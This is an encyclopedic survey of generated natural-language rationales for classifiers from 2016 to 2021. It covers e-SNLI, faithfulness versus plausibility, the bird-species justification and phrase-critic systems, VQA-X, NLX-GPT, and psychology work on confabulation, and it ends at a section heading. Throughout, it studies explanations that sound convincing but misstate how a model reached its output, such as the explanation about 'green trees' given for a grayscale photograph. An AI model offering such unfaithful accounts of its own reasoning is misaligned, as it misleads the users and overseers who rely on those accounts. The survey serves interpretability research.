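# Generated natural-language rationales and post-hoc rationalization, 2016 to 2021

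## What a free-text rationale is, and what makes one post-hoc

A free-text rationale is one or more sentences, generated by a machine-learning model, that give a reason for the model's prediction. Between 2016 and 2021, researchers built many systems that generated them, first for photographs and then for written text. They trained neural networks on sentences written by people, and the results were often fluent. A small research literature developed on the separate question of whether the generated sentences described how the network had reached its prediction.

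*e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018) presents a dataset of human explanations for natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one sentence, the premise, entails another, the hypothesis ("entailment"), contradicts it ("contradiction"), or does neither ("neutral"). In one example, the premise describes a child laughing in a yellow plastic swing while a dark-haired woman stands behind her, and the hypothesis is that a young mother is playing with her daughter in a swing. The label is "neutral", and the explanation reads, "Child does not imply daughter and woman does not imply mother."

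An annotator who already had the label wrote that sentence to explain why the label was right, and it does so well. Now suppose that a neural network outputs "neutral" followed by the same eleven words. The sentence is still true of the two descriptions, and it is evidence that the network has learned what people write about such pairs. A user would probably also like to conclude that the network answered "neutral" because it compared "child" with "daughter" and found that one does not follow from the other. The network may have done this, but Camburu and colleagues cite a finding by Gururangan and colleagues that a classifier given only the hypothesis picks the right label 67% of the time, because certain words in the hypotheses tend to go with certain labels. A network that relied on such a shortcut could answer "neutral" without comparing anything and still output the sentence about daughters.

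### The parts of a system

Most of these systems combine a classifier with a text generator. The classifier takes an input, assigns a probability to each label on a fixed list, and predicts the most probable label. The generator outputs a sentence one word at a time, and the probability of each word depends on the input and the words before it. Researchers train the generator by adjusting it to give a higher probability to the word a person wrote at each position.

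In a joint model, also known as a self-rationalizing model, one network outputs both the label and the explanation. In a pipeline, or explain-then-predict system, one model generates an explanation from the input and another predicts the label from that explanation.

Besides NLI, much of the early work used visual question answering, in which a model receives an image and a question about it and returns a short answer. Researchers often scored the generated sentences with BLEU, which measures how many word sequences a generated text shares with reference texts that people wrote. BLEU does not measure whether the meanings match. Removing both occurrences of "not" from the sentence about daughters reverses its meaning, but all nine remaining words and six of the eight remaining word pairs still match the original.

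An older kind of explanation, the extractive rationale, marks a subset of the input words as the reason for the prediction. For the swing pair, it might consist of "mother" and "daughter". Extractive rationales are less expressive, since no selection of words from the input can state that one thing doesn't imply another. But they are easier to check, because an experimenter can delete the marked words and see whether the prediction changes. This test doesn't work for a phrase like "does not imply", which isn't in the input, so tests of free-text rationales have had to be less direct.

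### Faithfulness and plausibility

The usual vocabulary comes from *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), an opinion paper that draws on earlier usage. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people. Faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. An explanation can have either property without the other. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a text generator trained on human explanations, whose output accompanies a model's decisions. They write that such a system favors plausibility and offers "no faithfulness guarantee". They think confusing the two properties is dangerous. A judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a convincing reason, may well assume the model used that reason. If it didn't, the judge would have been better off with a clumsy explanation, which would have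 been easier to doubt.

People's ratings of an explanation cannot measure its faithfulness, because a rater who knew how the model worked would not need the explanation. For much the same reason, nobody can write a training set of faithful explanations. A test of faithfulness also should not depend on gold labels, the answers marked correct in a dataset. A faithful explanation of a mistake should show the mistaken reasoning, but comparing explanations with the right answer favors those that match what people think the model should have done.

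Jacovi and Goldberg are also wary of judging explanations by how much they help a user. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon do better with the highlights than without them, because highlighted content words signal a correct answer, even though those words played no part in the decision. This artificial example shows that an explanation can carry useful information about a model without describing its reasoning.

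What a "true reasoning process" is, they do not define. They collected instead the assumptions on which existing tests rest:

- **The model assumption:** two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. A method that explains two identically behaving models differently is therefore unfaithful.
- **The prediction assumption:** on similar inputs, a model makes similar decisions if and only if its reasoning is similar. Different explanations for similar inputs and outputs then count against the method.
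- **The linearity assumption:** some parts of the input matter more than others, and each contributes independently. This is what licenses the test of deleting words.

None of these assumptions is safe to take literally. Two sorting programs can return identical lists by different steps, so the model assumption is not true in general. The prediction assumption is more useful for refuting an explanation method than for confirming it, because a refutation needs only one suitable pair of cases, while a confirmation would require checking a very large number of inputs.

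Jacovi and Goldberg's last argument is that an explanation is an approximation, so it loses information and will always depart from the model's reasoning on some inputs. A researcher who looks for a counterexample should therefore expect to find one. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that faithfulness is a matter of degree, and that the useful question is whether a method is faithful enough for a given model and task, or for a given region of inputs. This is hard to dispute when the explanation is eleven words long and the network has millions of parameters. It also means that a single counterexample matters less than how often and how badly the explanations fail. They left measuring the degree of faithfulness as an open challenge.

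### What "post-hoc" means

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) divided the ways of making a model understandable into transparency, which concerns how the model works, and post-hoc explanation, which concerns what else one can learn from it. Text explanations are post-hoc, as are visualizations and comparisons to similar examples. They are attractive because a developer can add them to an opaque model afterwards without losing accuracy. Lipton's main example of text explanation was a system by Krening and colleagues in which one model chooses actions and another turns the first model's internal state into a verbal account of strategy. The second model was trained to match what human players had said, so, as Lipton pointed out, its accounts may be plausible and still misdescribe the agent's decisions. Lipton warned more generally that developers who optimize explanations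 to satisfy people may end up, deliberately or not, with misleading ones, and compared this to college admissions, where talk of "leadership" or "originality" has often disguised racial or gender discrimination.

Lipton's category is broad, and Lipton admits that its border with transparency is not absolute. For generated rationales, it is more useful to call an explanation post-hoc only if the decision did not depend on it. If the generator is removed after training, the classifier returns the same label. Such an explanation can still be accurate, just as a flight recorder can record a flight accurately without influencing it. But the recorder's sensors are wired to the controls and have been tested, whereas the connection between a decision and a generated sentence needs to be checked.

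The word "rationalizing" also needs care because it has two uses. In ordinary English it means inventing a respectable reason after the fact. In some machine-learning papers it means only that the generator receives the label as one of its inputs. One of the models that Camburu and colleagues built has this design. The label is the first word of the explanation, and the generator continues from there. This design gives some reason for suspicion, since a generator that has the label can produce a justification for it whether the label is right or wrong, but it does not show that the justification is invented.

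Some researchers aimed to justify a model's output rather than describe its reasoning. *Generating Visual Explanations* (Hendricks, Akata and colleagues, 2016), a paper on naming birds in photographs, distinguishes introspection from justification. The distinction follows 2014 work by Or Biran and Kathleen McKeown on justifying predictions to users. An introspective explanation describes how the model reached its output, as in "This is a western grebe because filter 2 has a high activation." A justification gives the visual evidence that fits the output, as in "This is a western grebe because it has red eyes." Hendricks and colleagues chose justification because they thought it would be more useful to people who do not know how computer vision works. Tim Miller's survey *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) makes the same distinction, holding that a justification explains why a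 decision is good and need not describe how it was made.

On this view, a sentence about red eyes is not defective just because the network may have relied on the water in the background. This defense is fair within limits, but the same papers recommend their sentences for purposes that justification cannot serve. Hendricks and colleagues say that users are more likely to trust a system that can justify its predictions, and Camburu and colleagues have in mind a user who needs to judge whether a model is reliable. A good argument for the label gives that user a reason to accept the label, but it is evidence that the model will be reliable in the next case only if the model used something like the same argument.

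The same ambiguity appears in the largest public program of the period, at the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA). In August 2016 its manager told prospective contractors, in the slides Gunning (2016), *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, that an explanation "justifies" a system's recommendation to its user, but also that users would understand the system's rationale. The program began in May 2017 with 11 development teams and ran for four years. One idea behind it, according to Gunning and Aha (2019), *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, was to extend image-captioning methods to a second network that would generate explanations without explicitly identifying the features the original network used. A team led from the University of California, Berkeley, where Hendricks worked, developed both post-hoc and introspective explanations under the program.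 DARPA planned to measure success by users' satisfaction, task performance, trust, and mental model of the system. Only the mental-model measure, which included whether users could predict what the system would do, comes close to measuring faithfulness.

### Precedents in expert systems and psychology

Explanations that depart from a program's reasoning are older than neural text generators, and some designers wanted them. Early expert systems, which reasoned from rules supplied by specialists, explained a conclusion by putting into words the rules they had applied. According to the review *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), developers found this inadequate and turned to justifications. In *Reconstructive expert system explanation*, Wick and Thompson (1992) argued that a trace of the reasoning suits the engineers who maintain a system far better than it suits users. They proposed a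 separate problem-solving process that built the explanation from parts of the actual reasoning and additional knowledge of the subject.

Wick (1994), in *Explanation as a Primary Task in Problem Solving*, acknowledged that if a system's strategy is too complicated for a user, the explanation can substitute a simpler one that the system never followed. Wick saw this as a strength and thought that human experts do much the same, filling in a partial memory of their reasoning with textbook knowledge. But the designers of such systems separated explanation from reasoning deliberately and knew which parts of an explanation came from the reasoning, whereas nobody knows this about a sentence from a trained generator.

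The best-known evidence that people can wrongly explain their own behavior comes from Nisbett and Wilson (1977), *Telling More Than We Can Know*. In one study, 52 passersby judged the quality of four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row, and they chose the right-most pair over the left-most by almost four to one. When asked for their reasons, none mentioned position, and when the interviewer raised it, virtually all denied that it had played a part. Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people explain their behavior by naming a plausible cause rather than consulting a record of their thinking, and that they are right when the real cause happens to be both noticeable and plausible. Nisbett and Wilson also acknowledge that the passersby may have denied the effect to avoid looking silly.

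Another experiment in the same article is more useful here because it had a control group. Subjects read a portfolio about a woman, rated her on four qualities, and reported how various factors had influenced each rating. Observers who had read no portfolio guessed how such factors would influence such ratings. Their guesses matched the self-reports closely, with correlations between 0.77 and 0.99. Both groups were accurate about the intelligence ratings. For the other three qualities, the subjects' reports had almost no positive relation to the true effects, and the observers' guesses were about as accurate. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that even a correct report is not evidence of self-knowledge unless it is more accurate than an informed outsider's guess.

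Psychologists still dispute how far the skepticism extends. Smith and Miller objected in 1978 that Nisbett and Wilson had compared individual reports with effects measured across groups. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) revives this objection in a discussion of current methods for putting a model's internal states into words. "Choice blindness" experiments, in which people given deceptive cues justify choices they never made, support the skepticism and are the starting point for *People confabulate with high confidence* (Rebouillat, Leonetti and Kouider, 2021). *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence against it. Participants made 100 choices between homes to rent or movies to watch, then said how much weight they had given to each of nine attributes. Their reported weights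 agreed well with those a statistical model recovered from the choices, with average correlations of 0.57 for movies and 0.80 or more for homes. Participants also reported the weights more accurately than observers who had seen all their choices and were paid for accuracy.

So people can sometimes pass Nisbett and Wilson's test. The sentence about daughters and mothers could not pass it on its own, whichever network generated it, because anyone who reads the two descriptions and the word "neutral" can write that sentence without knowing anything about the network.

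## Image classifiers trained to justify their labels

In 2016, Hendricks and colleagues built what was, to their knowledge, the first system to justify a deep network's image classifications in natural language. It named the species of birds in the Caltech-UCSD Birds dataset, which has 11,788 photographs of 200 species. They chose birds because an ordinary caption rarely explains why a bird belongs to one species and not another. A caption about a large bird with a white neck and a black back, sitting in the water, fits one photograph of a western grebe but could also fit a Laysan albatross. They called such a sentence a description. A definition gives the usual features of a species, whether or not the photograph shows them. An explanation has to include features that set the species apart, and only those visible in the photograph. For the grebe, these are a long white neck, a pointy yellow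 beak and a red eye.

These requirements concern the species and the photograph, not the classifier, because Hendricks and colleagues had openly chosen to justify its labels rather than describe how it reached them.

### From photograph to sentence

The system starts with an existing bird classifier that is right 84% of the time. The classifier converts a photograph into 8,192 numbers, called features, and predicts the species from them. The sentence generator consists of two stacked LSTMs, recurrent networks that process a sentence word by word and retain information about earlier words. The first LSTM takes in the previous word. The second takes in the first one's output, the same image features and a vector that represents the predicted species, and assigns a probability to every possible next word. The system draws a word at random according to these probabilities and repeats the process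 until it draws an end marker.

To make the species vector, Hendricks and colleagues trained another network to caption the photographs and averaged its internal state over the sentences for each species. The label given to the generator therefore also summarizes how people describe birds of that species.

To train the generator, they minimized

$$L_R-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\tilde w\sim p(w\mid I,C)}\left[R_D(\tilde w)\right]$$

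where $I$ is the photograph, $C$ is its species, $\tilde w$ is a sentence drawn from the generator, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second term. The first term, the relevance loss, is the usual objective for text generators, the negative log-likelihood of the sentences that people wrote:

$$L_R=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(w_t\mid w_{1:t-1},I,C)$$

Here $N$ is the number of training examples in a batch, $T$ is the length of the sentence, $w_t$ is its word at position $t$, and $w_{1:t-1}$ are the words before it. (The paper prints this loss without the minus sign, but minimizing that version would make the human sentences less likely.)

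A generator trained only on the relevance loss learns to write ordinary captions. People often wrote sentences that fit many species, such as "This is a white bird with grey wings." The second term therefore rewards sentences that identify the species. The reward, $R_D(\tilde w)=p(C\mid\tilde w)$, is the probability that a separate sentence classifier assigns to the correct species given only the generated sentence. Hendricks and colleagues trained this classifier on the human sentences and then kept it fixed. It identified the correct species for 22% of new human sentences, compared with 0.5% for random guessing.

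Ordinary gradient descent cannot optimize this reward directly. The generator's output is a series of discrete word choices, and a tiny change in the network's weights does not change a chosen word by a tiny amount. Hendricks and colleagues used REINFORCE, a reinforcement learning algorithm based on the identity

$$\nabla_W\,\mathbb{E}\left[R_D(\tilde w)\right]=\mathbb{E}\left[R_D(\tilde w)\,\nabla_W\log p(\tilde w)\right]$$

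where $W$ stands for the generator's weights. The right-hand side only requires the gradient of the sentence's log-probability, which is well defined. In practice, the generator samples a sentence for a photograph of a cardinal, perhaps "a red bird with black cheeks." The sentence classifier scores it, and the update makes that sentence more probable in proportion to the score.

The photograph $I$ appears in the relevance loss but not in the reward. Because the generator already has the species as an input, it can get a high reward with a sentence typical of the species, whatever the photograph shows. The classifier's decision appears in neither term, because $C$ is the correct species during training and the predicted species replaces it only when the system is in use. The generator shares the classifier's features, but the objective does not favor the features that decided the label.

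### Five versions compared

Hendricks and colleagues compared five versions of the generator, which differed in their inputs and in whether training included the reward. They scored the sentences in several ways:

- METEOR and CIDEr compare a generated sentence with what people wrote about the same photograph. METEOR counts matching words, including synonyms. CIDEr counts matching word sequences and gives more weight to rare ones, so "red eyes" is worth more than "this bird."
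- For the class rank, they compared each generated sentence with the human sentences for all 200 species and noted where the correct species came in order of similarity. A rank of 1 is best.
- For the expert rank, two experienced bird watchers looked at 91 photographs and ordered the five sentences for each by how well they explained the classification. A random order would give every version an average of 3.

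| Version | Receives photograph | Receives species | Reward in training | METEOR | CIDEr | Class rank | Expert rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definition | no | yes | no | 27.9 | 43.8 | 15.82 | 2.92 |
| Description | yes | no | no | 27.7 | 42.0 | 24.43 | 3.11 |
| Explanation-label | yes | yes | no | 28.1 | 44.7 | 17.69 | 2.97 |
| Explanation-discriminative | yes | no | yes | 28.8 | 51.9 | 19.80 | 3.22 |
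| Explanation (full model) | yes | yes | yes | 29.2 | 56.7 | 13.12 | 2.78 |

The full model came first on every measure, but the definition model also did well, even though it never receives the photograph and outputs the same sentence for every picture of a species. Its sentences were closer to what people wrote about individual photographs than the description model's were. The bird watchers ranked it second, only 0.14 of a rank behind the full model. (The text of the March 2016 preprint puts the description model second, but its table does not.) When Hendricks and colleagues retrained the definition model with the reward, its CIDEr score rose from 43.8 to 51.7, almost the score of the version that had the photograph and the reward but not the species.

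Two raters and 91 photographs are weak evidence for the exact order. But all three versions that received the species did better than both versions that did not, according to both experts' favorites and the class ranks. To a bird watcher, a good explanation of a label seems to consist largely of facts about the species, which a generator can supply without using the photograph.

A second study tested whether the sentences helped people identify a bird. Five crowd workers read each sentence and chose which of two photographs it belonged to, and Hendricks and colleagues counted a success if at least four chose correctly. The full model's sentences succeeded for 56% of 200 photographs, and plain descriptions for 52%. Guessing would succeed about 19% of the time, so both kinds of sentence were informative, but the difference between them was only eight photographs.

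Hendricks and colleagues also ran the sentence classifier on the generated sentences. It identified the species from 59% of the full model's sentences, compared with 22% of the description model's and 22% of the human sentences. The researchers did not consider this a fair comparison, because they had trained the full model with a reward for sentences that this same classifier could identify. Still, the gap shows how far the reward had moved the generator from the way people describe a particular bird toward what is typical of its species.

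### What the label contributes

Scott Reed and colleagues had collected the training sentences, five for each photograph, by asking annotators for details of the bird's appearance. Hendricks and colleagues acknowledge that these are "descriptions as opposed to explanations." Many annotators, for example, left out the striking red eyes of the bronzed cowbird. In XAITK's *Natural Language Explanations for Fine-grained Image Classification*, the model's entry in a collection of explainable-AI software, the developers present training on descriptions as an advantage, because users need no expert explanations to train the system. But since the annotators gave no reasons for the labels, the network never learned when one thing is a reason for another. The system itself supplies even the word "because," printing "This is a Kentucky warbler because" before the generated text.

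In a test that appears in the preprint but not in the published version, Hendricks and colleagues gave the generator a photograph of one species and the label of another. Given the label "painted bunting," it described a cliff swallow as "a small bird with a red belly and a blue head," although the photograph contained no such colors. It described a Baltimore oriole with the same label as a colorful bird with a red belly, a green head and a yellow throat. Hendricks and colleagues noted that red and yellow are close to the oriole's real yellow-orange, and took this as a sign that the photograph had influenced the sentence. But the generator produced an identical sentence for the photograph of an actual painted bunting, so the label seems to have determined all of it in this case.

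Other examples show that the sentences depend on the photograph as well as the label. Given the label "Baltimore oriole," the generator described the cliff swallow as a small bird with a black head and a small beak, and did not mention orange. Downy woodpeckers often have a red spot on the head, and the definition model mentioned it for all of them. The full model mentioned it for a bird that had the spot and omitted it for one that did not. How much each input matters varies with the species, and Hendricks and colleagues noted that labels like "painted bunting" have an especially strong influence.

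In the published version, Hendricks and colleagues discuss the classifier's mistakes, including a Laysan albatross that it labeled a cactus wren. The generator justified the label by calling the albatross "a brown and white spotted bird with a long pointed beak," which fits the photograph and also resembles the definition of a cactus wren. The spots may have misled the classifier, but the generator had received "cactus wren" as an input, which made it likely to mention spots whatever the classifier relied on. Readers therefore cannot tell from the sentence whether the spots or something else in the picture caused the mistake.

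The main scores provide no further evidence on this point, because Hendricks and colleagues computed them only for photographs that the classifier had labeled correctly. They explained that it was unclear whether the text for a mistake should resemble the correct species or the predicted one, but neither is the right standard for a faithful explanation. The trends were the same when they included the mistakes.

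### Justification without a decision

Vedantam, Bengio and colleagues (2017) wrote in *Context-aware Captions from Context-agnostic Supervision* that the 2016 method provides "post-hoc rationalizations." In the main text, they explain that the method describes why an image belongs to the predicted class, not why the model thinks so. But in the appendix, shortly after the phrase about rationalizations, they describe the aim of the 2016 work as explaining why a classifier thought an image contained a particular class.

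Vedantam and colleagues wanted something else, a sentence that tells a person why a bird belongs to one species and not to a similar one. They trained an ordinary captioning model that receives the photograph and a species, and then searched for the sentence $s$ that maximizes

$$\log p(s\mid c_t,I)-(1-\lambda)\log p(s\mid c_d,I)$$

where $c_t$ is the true species and $c_d$ is the one to rule out. Here $\lambda$ is a number between 0 and 1. At $\lambda=1$ the second species has no influence, and lower values penalize words that would suit it equally well. When the model had to distinguish a Tennessee warbler from a mourning warbler, which also has a green hue, it wrote about the white eyebrow. When the alternative was a black-and-white warbler, it wrote about the green color.

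To test the method, they asked people to describe a bird so that nobody would confuse it with the birds in six photographs of the other species. They then used a variant of CIDEr to measure how closely the generated sentences matched these descriptions. The best version scored 18.5, and the ordinary captioning model scored 12.3. A version that received the names of both species but no photograph scored 16.1. Comparing it with the ordinary model is a little unfair, since the ordinary model was not told which species to rule out. Still, the result fits the pattern of 2016, in which information about the species raised scores considerably. The version without the photograph did make mistakes about individual birds, such as wrongly giving a green kingfisher a red chest.

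In this procedure, the researchers supply both species and the model justifies the true one, so no classifier makes a decision. The 2016 generator is a similar model with a classifier in front of it. Vedantam and colleagues tested it with the true species in place of the classifier's prediction, and it scored higher than their own model, with 20.4 on its own and 21.5 with their search method added.

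### The phrase-critic

Hendricks returned to the problem of explanations that mention features typical of a species but absent from the photograph. In *Grounding Visual Explanations*, Hendricks, Hu and colleagues (2018) write that a system may learn to justify its prediction by naming a common attribute "without even looking at the image." In a workshop version, *Grounding Visual Explanations (Extended Abstract)*, Hendricks, Hu and colleagues (2017) had traced the problem to the 2016 reward, which only weakly ensures that the bird parts in a sentence are in the picture. Their example is a pigeon guillemot with a black beak, which the 2016 model had described as orange.

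Their remedy leaves the generator as it is and adds a second model, the phrase-critic, to choose among its sentences:

1. The 2016 generator samples 100 candidate sentences for a photograph.
2. A set of grammatical rules extracts phrases such as "red beak" and "black face" from each candidate.
3. An existing grounding model, trained on everyday photographs and not on birds, finds the region of the picture that best matches each phrase. It returns a box around the region and a score for the match.
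4. The phrase-critic combines the phrases, regions and scores into one relevance score for the sentence.
5. The system discards candidates that the generator considers too improbable and outputs the remaining one with the highest relevance score.

The fourth step is necessary because the raw scores are not comparable. A belly has vaguer outlines than an eye, so a correct "yellow belly" may score much lower than a correct "yellow eye." The fifth step excludes sentences like "This is a bird with a long neck, long neck, and red beak," whose scores would otherwise count the same neck twice.

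To train the critic, Hendricks and colleagues needed sentences that were wrong in small ways. Sentences from other photographs did not work well, because they were often either too obviously wrong or accidentally right. So they altered the human sentences, turning "red head" into "black head," for example, or "yellow belly" into "yellow beak." They made ten false sentences for each photograph and minimized

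$$\max(0,\;S^{\text{false}}-S^{\text{true}}+1)$$

where $S^{\text{true}}$ and $S^{\text{false}}$ are the critic's scores for the true sentence and the altered one. The loss falls to zero once the true sentence leads by at least one point.

For the evaluation, crowd workers checked whether each phrase matched the photograph, for 2,000 photographs and with three workers on each. When the system chose the most fluent of the 100 candidates, which was the baseline, every phrase was correct in 52% of sentences. With the phrase-critic this rose to 62%. Using the grounding model's average score without the critic gave 50%. (These figures come from the table in Hendricks and colleagues. Their running text has slightly lower ones, with 60% for the critic and 51% for the baseline.)

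With the critic, almost four in ten sentences still contained something that was not in the picture, compared with about half for the baseline. The share of correct individual phrases rose only from 76.6% to 78.0%. Hendricks and colleagues suggest that whole sentences improved more because the critic learned to compare whole sentences. A critic that gave higher scores to sentences with fewer phrases would produce the same pattern, since those sentences have fewer chances to be wrong.

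### Agreement with the picture and agreement with the classifier

The phrase-critic checks a sentence against the photograph without using the classifier's computation. If a different classifier had assigned the same label for different reasons, the critic would give the same candidate sentences the same scores. Hendricks and colleagues also applied the critic to everyday photographs whose captions other researchers had altered by inserting one wrong word. It distinguished correct captions from altered ones with 87% accuracy, compared with 64% for the best earlier model. This shows that the critic detects errors well, but the task involved no classification to explain.

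A sentence can therefore be right about the bird but wrong about the classifier, or the reverse. In one of the critic's failures, a bird with a black beak is holding a red fruit, and the chosen sentence describes the beak as red. A classifier could make the same mistake, and "red beak" would then accurately report what it used. A better critic would remove the phrase whether or not the classifier had made that mistake, and readers would lose a reason to doubt the system.

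The paper's "counterfactual" explanations have the same limitation. To explain why a cardinal is not a scarlet tanager, the system finds a typical tanager attribute that scores poorly on the photograph, such as black wings, and states that the bird does not have it. This helps tell the species apart, but it does not show that the classifier would have labeled the bird a scarlet tanager if its wings had been black, because nobody changed the wings and reran the classifier.

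The 2017 abstract by Hendricks and colleagues describes their aim as "justifications," in contrast to introspective explanations. The corresponding sentence in the 2018 paper uses "rationalizations" instead. *Generating visual explanations with natural language* (Hendricks, Rohrbach and colleagues, 2021) still sets the same two criteria for a system with a sampler and a phrase-critic: an explanation should identify the class and reflect the content of the image.

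*InterpNET* (Barratt, 2017) used the same birds but gave the generator the classifier's internal activations, on the assumption that these contain its reasoning. The best version, with two hidden layers in the classifier, reached a CIDEr score of 82.1, compared with 55.5 for a captioning model that received only the image features. Barratt took this as substantial evidence that the activations represent the reasoning behind a classification. But a version that received only the classifier's final probabilities for the 200 species scored 68.3, so almost half of the gain could be obtained from the classifier's output alone. Barratt suspected that this version had memorized the best sentence for each species. The remaining gain shows that activations help a generator imitate human descriptions of birds. However, these were the same descriptions as before, written by people who knew nothing about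 the network, so the training did not reward the generator for reporting what the activations were doing.

Recent work directly measures the connection between explanations and predictions. *Zero-Shot Faithful Textual Explanations via Directional-Derivative Influence on Predictions* (Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto, 2026) studies systems that explain a classifier by choosing short phrases from a list. Many of these systems choose phrases that match the image according to CLIP, a model that represents pictures and texts in a common space. This can produce odd explanations. In an example from *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025), a method called Text-To-Concept explained the label "cat" with the word "cushions."

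Yamauchi and colleagues instead ask what a phrase does to the classifier's score. They first learn a mapping from the classifier's features to CLIP's space. For a given phrase, they then find the direction $\hat v$ in which the features $z$ would have to move to match the phrase better, and they compute

$$g_c(z+\epsilon\hat v)-g_c(z)$$

where $g_c$ is the classifier's score for class $c$ and $\epsilon$ is a small step. If the result is negative, moving the features toward the phrase makes the class less likely, so the phrase is a poor candidate for the reason behind the label. Their own method chooses the phrases with the highest values, so its good results on this measure are close to automatic. The measure also depends on the learned mapping, which may put a phrase in the wrong place.

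The figures for the older methods do not have the first of these problems. Across five classifiers, the best phrase from Text-To-Concept counted against the label being explained for 35% to 49% of images, compared with 62% to 86% for random phrases. A match with the picture is therefore some evidence, though not reliable evidence, of what the classifier used.

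## Explanations of answers, driving and game play

From 2016 on, researchers collected sentences that people had written as reasons, unlike the descriptions of bird photographs, whose writers had no classification to explain. They trained networks on these sentences to explain answers to questions about photographs, the driving of a car and moves in a video game. Most of these systems have one module that decides and another that generates the explanation. They differ mainly in what information the second module receives from the first, and that information limits how much an explanation can reveal about the decision.

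### Answering first and explaining afterwards

*Multimodal Explanations* (Park, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) presented two datasets and a model that explains its answers with a sentence and a heat map. One dataset, VQA-X, covers visual question answering. Some answers, such as the color of a banana, leave little to explain, so Park and colleagues mostly looked for questions that, according to earlier annotations, a person must be at least nine years old to answer. They also included pairs of similar photographs for which the same question has different answers. For "Is the water calm?", one photograph shows waves and foam and the other shows the sun's reflection, so an explanation that ignored the picture would be wrong for one of them. Annotators saw the photograph, the question and the correct answer, and wrote what should follow the word "because." The dataset has 41,817 explanations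 for 32,886 question-answer pairs.

The other dataset, ACT-X, has 18,030 photographs of 397 activities, such as mowing a lawn or mountain biking. Annotators completed the sentence "I can tell the person is doing (action) because" with at least ten words and without naming the activity. Each photograph has three explanations. For a sample of photographs from both datasets, annotators also outlined the objects or regions that best justify the answer.

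These sentences are closer to explanations than the bird descriptions were. When Park and colleagues trained their model on ordinary descriptions, judges considered its sentences at least as good as the human explanations for 34.5% of VQA-X examples. Training on the explanations raised this to 45.1%. But the annotators explained why the dataset's answer was right, without knowing how a network would reach it.

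The model works in four steps:

1. One network converts the photograph into a 14 × 14 grid of features, and another encodes the question.
2. The answering module gives each of the 196 cells a weight, known as attention, and adds up the features in proportion to the weights. From this sum and the question, it chooses one of 3,000 answers.
3. The explanation module receives the answer and the answering module's combined representation of image and question. It uses them to compute new weights for the cells, which form the heat map.
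4. An LSTM generates the sentence from the question, the answer and the image features, which the module has added up according to the new weights.

The model produces its answer before the explanation module starts, so removing that module would not change the answer. Park and colleagues write that the model justifies its answer "post-hoc."

They did not train either set of weights on the outlines that people had drawn. They ranked the cells by weight and by how people had marked them, then computed the correlation between the two rankings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. On VQA-X, the explanation module's map had a correlation of 0.34 with the human marks, and the answering module's map had 0.22. On ACT-X, the figures were 0.39 and 0.01. A second measure, the distance between the two distributions of weight, gave a similar result. On ACT-X, the answering module's map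 was further from the human marks than a uniform map was.

Park and colleagues concluded that learning to generate explanations improves a model's ability to point at the evidence. This is true of the explanation module, but only the answering module's attention weights affect the answer, and on ACT-X those weights were almost unrelated to what people considered the evidence. The explanation module's attention map agreed much better with people. A user who sees that map may conclude that the model relied on a lawn mower, for example, when the answering module had given most of its weight to something else. Training on human explanations would produce this mismatch if it taught the explanation module what people cite, regardless of what the answer depended on.

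The correlations do not prove this, because two maps can overlap considerably and still agree with people to different degrees. Attention weights are also an imperfect record of what a network used, since the features of one cell carry some information about its surroundings. *Attentive Explanations* (Park, Hendricks and colleagues, 2016), an earlier version of the paper that used a smaller dataset, compared the two maps directly and found a correlation of 0.46 on VQA-X. Park and colleagues called this high, and it is higher than either map's correlation with the human marks, but the two maps can still differ considerably. In one example, the model puts most weight on the skis and the legs when it answers "skiing", then puts weight on other parts of the picture when it justifies the answer.

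The 2016 version was more open about this, showing users both maps so that they could check whether the model had used the same regions for the answer and the explanation. Park and colleagues wrote that the answering map may help people understand and debug a model but is not necessarily the best way to show evidence that agrees with human justifications. In the 2018 version, the explanation consists of the sentence and the explanation module's map.

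Wrong answers raise the same problem as the albatross that the bird classifier mistook for a cactus wren. To the question "Should we stop?", the 2016 model incorrectly answered "no," and the explanation was "Because the light is green." Park and colleagues suggested that the model had mistaken a red light for a green one. It may have, but the explanation module had received the question and the answer "no," and a green light is the obvious reason for not stopping. (In 2018 they also tested whether explanations help people guess when the model is wrong.)

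Many VQA-X explanations depend little on the photograph. Of the sentences that the 2016 model generated for new VQA-X examples, 29.7% were exact copies of training sentences, compared with 0.66% for ACT-X. *e-ViL* (Kayser, Camburu and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark for models that explain answers about images, notes that people could have guessed many of the human explanations without seeing the picture. For example, if the answer is "surfing," the woman is probably riding a wave on a surfboard. *NLX-GPT* (Sammani, Mukherjee and Deligiannis, 2022) reproduces the benchmark's scores for a generator that received only the question and the answer. That generator scored 18.6 on METEOR, close to the 19.7 of Park's model. On CIDEr, which gives more credit for rare phrases, it scored 49.9 against 82.7, so the photograph does contribute something.

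Sammani and colleagues blame the separation of the answering and explanation modules, which they say disconnects the explanation from the reasoning behind the answer. They call the modules completely independent, which is an exaggeration, since Park's explanation module receives features from the answering module. Their own model, NLX-GPT, is a single network that outputs the answer and then the explanation as one sequence of words, so they describe the explanation as "intrinsic".

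An experiment in *The Illusion of Competence* (Sieker, Junker and colleagues, 2024) suggests that a single network is not enough. The researchers gave NLX-GPT, Park's model and one other model grayscale photographs, and selected questions that the models answered correctly in color but incorrectly in grayscale. Asked about the season in one grayscale picture, NLX-GPT answered "fall" and explained that the trees were green and the grass was dry. The network had no information about the trees' color, so "green" must have come from what people usually write about trees.

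Park's model received no colors, but the participants saw the pictures in color and did not know about the change. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated the model's ability to recognize colors at 1.71 on average when they saw only its wrong answers, and at 2.25 when they also saw its explanations. The explanations made it harder to notice that the model had no color information.

### Aligning attention in a self-driving car

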